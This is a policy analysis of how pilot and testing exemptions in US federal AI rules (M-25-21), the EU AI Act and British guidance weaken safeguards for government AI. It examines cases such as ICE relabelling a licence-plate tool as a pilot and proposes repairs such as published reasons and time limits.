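The Home Office's tool would probably have failed the first stage. Specialists rejected 9 per cent of its summaries in the pilot. If only a third of those had serious errors by this plan's definition, the tool would have had about a one-in-fifty chance of passing.

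## How current rules treat pilots

An American immigration agency that tried the same summarising tool would face fewer safeguards in its first months than afterwards. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum to federal agencies usually known as M-25-21. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office (OMB), issued it in April 2025.

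The main safeguards apply only to high-impact uses. The memorandum lists many purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals, benefit fraud detection, and law enforcement's tracking of private vehicles over time.

### What an American agency can skip

An agency with a high-impact use must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews, monitor the results, and train the staff who operate the system. It must also keep humans accountable for the system, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Several of these duties carry qualifiers such as "when appropriate", but an agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system.

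A pilot of a "proposed" use is exempt from all seven on four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the seven safeguards where practicable.

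The opt-out lets people refuse to take part in a pilot, but they lose that option when the pilot ends, because none of the seven duties includes a right to refuse. Suppose a hospital invites a veteran to try a new system for deciding who needs a scan first. He may be unable to appeal its advice, but he can refuse to take part, as a volunteer in a drug trial can, and that is a reasonable exchange. Someone in immigration detention may also be unable to appeal, and may have no choice about taking part, because officials can decide that opting out is not possible for people they are holding.

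An undocumented driver who wanted to keep her car out of a trial of licence-plate cameras would have to give her plate number to the agency that wants to deport her. The condition may not cover her anyway, since it protects people who "interact with the AI", and driving past a camera hardly counts as interacting with it.

The other conditions rely on the agency's own judgement. Vought set no maximum number of people or months for a pilot, and a trial in only a few places can still reach many people. In a hypothetical trial, ten roadside cameras that each scan 20,000 cars a day would make 36 million scans in 180 days. If the software misread one plate in a thousand, it would make 36,000 mistakes, any of which could match the plate of someone the agency was looking for. The official who certifies such a trial is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

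An agency can also ask its chief AI officer to waive a safeguard, but this takes more work and attracts more attention than certifying a pilot. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, based on a risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver. It need not publish a pilot's certification or the reasons for it, so an agency that can call its system a pilot has little reason to seek a waiver. In April 2026 FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. One of the few covered a document search tool at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

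Ordinary law, including the Constitution and the statutes on privacy and discrimination, still applies during a pilot. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed when an agency ignores it cannot sue on that ground alone. It also excludes national security systems and any software that only follows human-written rules. The safeguards would probably not have covered a federal copy of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud system, at any stage, because its "logic trees" would not count as AI.

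### After the April deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or switch off the systems that lacked them. The Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs told FedScoop they had complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed that the independent review was not finished. The Justice Department and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had published no update. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although it had a year's notice of the deadline.

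Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the update with the January version. The most striking change was to the entry for a tool that ICE had been using since September 2025 to capture and analyse licence plates. In January, ICE had described every safeguard for the tool as in progress. In July, it relabelled the tool a pilot without giving a reason and deleted all the safeguard entries.

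ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, but outsiders cannot tell because Homeland Security did not answer FedScoop's questions before publication. Still, the exemption is for a "proposed" use, and that word hardly fits a tool that had gone into operation ten months earlier. Without the new label, ICE would have had to complete the safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool.

Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department, instead decided that an identity-checking tool for travellers was not high-impact after all, and erased safeguard entries it had already filled in. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification when they make that decision about a use on the presumed list, but FedScoop found none. Das and colleagues had found that such justifications were missing across the government. The memorandum does not require a public reason for moving a use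 to pilot status.

Some of these labels were probably careless. The January inventory listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. The Coast Guard had no obvious motive to hide a rescue tool. But careless labels can still leave people without recourse. ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, yet the January inventory still listed it as pre-deployment. Someone whose answers it mistranslated that winter could have read the public inventory and concluded that the tool was not yet in use. Homeland Security has since corrected the entry and added the supplier, the risks and the steps it takes to reduce them.

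### Consent and silence in Europe

European law sets much stricter requirements for tests. The EU's AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including many in welfare, policing, migration and asylum. Article 60 allows developers, including agencies that build their own systems, to test high-risk systems on real people before the systems enter service. The purpose, according to Recital 141, is to speed up development, with guarantees for the people involved.

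The developer first sends a test plan to a national regulator. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This is a weakness, because an understaffed regulator could approve a dangerous test by failing to review the plan in time. The people in the test must still normally give their own explicit consent.

Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, the developer must explain a test's purpose, conditions and likely length to people before they agree to take part. It must also tell them how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or ignored. They can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and they receive a dated copy of their consent.

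A test can last six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the regulator and explains why. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The regulator can inspect without warning. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test, and it is liable for any damage under existing law.

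The EU AI Act's rules for real-world testing resemble those for drug trials, and both have difficulty protecting people who depend on whoever is asking for their consent. An asylum seeker may doubt that she can safely refuse a request from the office that will decide her claim. Article 61 requires consent to be freely given, which might make hers invalid, but Article 60 requires special protection only for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so a healthy adult in a detention centre does not qualify. EU data protection law discourages relying on consent when a public authority has much more power than the person it asks. However, the European Commission treats consent to a test as separate from consent to the use of personal data, so that principle does not automatically apply to tests.

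### Police, borders and armies

The police can skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as it might when cameras scan a crowd. But neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people in it, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. Read literally, this means officers could not stop someone because of an alert, which they did in London's facial recognition trials. They could do little more than run the system in shadow mode, without acting on its output. The rule is hard to enforce because people who don't know about a test cannot report that it harmed them.

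Migration authorities have no exception like the one for law enforcement. Under Article 60, an asylum office that wanted to test a summarising tool would need the claimants' consent. The distinction may be hard to apply at a border, where the same officers check asylum seekers and look for smugglers, because a smuggling investigation counts as law enforcement.

Migration and policing systems share an exception to the publicity rules. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 49* puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Developers also register less detail about tests of these systems. They leave out the summary of the test plan, one of the five items listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex IX*.

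Under the EU AI Act, the public cannot see database entries for tests of asylum systems, and can see entries for other tests only if the developer agrees. The difference matters more once testing ends. When a welfare agency puts a high-risk system into service, its entry becomes public, but the entry for an asylum system stays hidden. Journalists and charities, who exposed many of the failures in welfare systems, would have to learn of the asylum system some other way.

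The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but left all of these exceptions in place. It extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and let governments set up similar tests for others, such as vehicles.

The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later adopts a military targeting tool, the Act applies to the police's use of it, but not to its first use in a war. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, also includes an exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a civilian agency cannot use it to avoid Article 60.

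### Stricter for a test than for the real thing

The same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in use, which include risk management, human oversight and, for many systems, telling people about them.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for purposes such as welfare, policing and asylum | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Public authorities' systems already in use by then | When their design changes significantly, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
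| AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Purely military systems | Never |

The databases include the Schengen Information System, which the EU AI Act's *Annex X* lists partly for its role in returning people who are in Europe illegally. They also include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers from outside the EU. Their deadline under the Act's *Article 111* is only five months later than the final one for other public systems. They benefit more from the rule on redesigns, because a significant redesign brings the deadline forward for a welfare agency's software but not for these databases.

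Because of the delay, the Act also now makes a careful trial harder than an immediate launch. Articles 60 and 61, which govern tests, have applied since August 2026, but the duties for systems in use do not start until December 2027. A ministry that tests an asylum tool now needs a plan, a regulator's approval and the claimants' consent. If it puts the tool straight into service, the Act requires none of these, and the ministry has until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Data protection law and the Act's outright bans apply either way.

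Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, and the European Union adds that national regulators were not ready. Companies can reasonably object to meeting unfinished standards, but this doesn't justify postponing every duty. The Act will require a welfare or asylum office to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases, which the office can do without a technical standard by adding a sentence to a letter.

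### Guidance in Britain

Britain has no special exemption for pilots, mainly because it has few binding AI rules to exempt them from. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, which include keeping meaningful human control and being open with the public about where the government uses AI.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for a public record of any tool that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public. The form lists "pilot" among the phases a tool can be in, so the standard was clearly meant to cover unfinished systems too. Central government departments have had to follow it since 2024, but it is government policy, not statute, and departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

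The Home Office has no records of its two asylum tools because, it says, development began before registration became mandatory. That might excuse a late record for the 2024 pilots, but it is a poor excuse for having none for the full launches in July 2025 and April 2026.

General law gives people in pilots more protection than the AI guidance does. An organisation must assess the risks to people's data before it starts any high-risk processing, whether or not it calls the project a trial. The public sector equality duty also applies from the start. South Wales Police were still running trials of facial recognition software when, the Court of Appeal held, they failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. But British data protection law gives people specific rights over automated decisions only when no human is meaningfully involved. The Home Office can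 say that a caseworker decides every asylum claim, which puts its tools outside those rights.

Open Rights Group's legal opinion on the asylum tools argues that ignoring the Playbook is probably unlawful, which would make the guidance enforceable. Guidance is not law, but English courts expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 2015, when it ruled that the Home Office had unlawfully refused a student's visa application. Officials had refused it because his bank statements covered too few days, although the department's policy was to ask for missing documents first.

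The Playbook is vaguer than that policy. A judge can easily establish whether an official asked for a bank statement, but a department has plenty of room to argue about what "meaningful human control" means. The complaint about openness is stronger, because the minister has admitted that claimants are not specifically told about the tools. The opinion is also advice commissioned by a campaign group, and a court might disagree.

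### Secrecy, cheap learning and urgency

Governments have three main arguments for lighter rules at the first stage. One is that publicity would help the people they are trying to catch. If the police announced which station they would scan and when, a wanted man would avoid it. That is a good reason to hide the place and time of a test, but not to hide its error rate or the fact that it happened. Statewatch's *Automating authority* objects that the EU is building its infrastructure for security AI "away from the public eye".

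The need for secrecy also doesn't explain some of the exceptions. ICE left its licence-plate tool on the public inventory, so deleting the safeguard entries did not hide the tool from anyone. In Europe, only regulators and the Commission can read the non-public section, so including a summary there would not tip off smugglers. The regulator that approved the test already has the full plan and loses little without the summary. But without it, the Commission has more difficulty comparing tests across countries and noticing when two have failed in the same way.

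A better argument for exempting pilots is that they let an agency learn whether a tool works before it spends much on it. Most new ideas don't work, and an agency that has to write a long assessment before trying anything may try very little, or may skip the trial and buy the finished product. An agency can reasonably postpone public hearings and a full cost analysis until it knows whether the tool works. It makes much less sense to excuse a pilot from testing and monitoring, because that is how the agency learns from it. Notice and appeals also require few resources when few people are involved, and they reveal errors that staff might miss.

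An emergency can justify skipping safeguards for a few days. Rescuers searching a flooded town for survivors, for example, shouldn't have to finish an impact assessment before they use software to help. M-25-21 already allows a waiver when a safeguard would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, and agencies should use it for emergencies because it leaves a public record. ICE could have sought a waiver for its licence-plate tool if it believed that stopping its use would do serious damage.

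### Possible repairs

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that every downgrade should come with at least a written justification. His proposal would add almost no work, and OMB could easily extend it to systems that return to pilot status. The European rules suggest two stronger changes, a fixed time limit and a ban on using a test's results against people who have not agreed to take part. Someone outside the agency could also approve each pilot, as regulators are supposed to do in Europe.

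| Repair | Effect on ICE's licence-plate tool | Help for people who cannot refuse | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reason for each change of label | ICE would have had to explain itself | Little, unless someone acts on the explanation | A vague sentence might satisfy the rule |
| Twelve-month limit, counted from first use | The pilot would have ended by September 2026 | Limits how long they face an unproven system | Some useful trials take longer |
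| Outside approval | Someone other than ICE would have judged the new label | Depends on who approves | Delay, or approval by silence |
| No adverse use without consent | Agents could not have acted on the tool's output | Protects them during the test | Does not reveal how staff will use the output |

The time limit should count from the day a system first affects anyone, whatever the agency calls it. Otherwise an agency could run a tool for a year, relabel it and start again. This rule and the published reasons take little enough work that both can apply to every pilot, including harmless ones.

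Outside approval is harder to judge because its value depends on the regulator's staffing. A regulator with enough staff might have asked ICE why a tool in operation since September was described as only a proposal. An understaffed regulator would delay the plan by a month and then approve it, which could be worse than no review because the agency could then claim outside approval.

The ban on adverse use would help detained people and undocumented drivers most, because it doesn't depend on their being able to refuse, complain or hire a lawyer. While the ban is in place, ICE could measure how often its cameras misread plates by comparing a sample of readings with the photographs, without stopping any drivers. The ban can't last through an entire staged deployment, since an agency eventually has to find out what its officers do with the results. At that point people need notice and a way to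 appeal. M-25-21 lets a pilot omit the appeal, and it calls for notice only where people can opt out.
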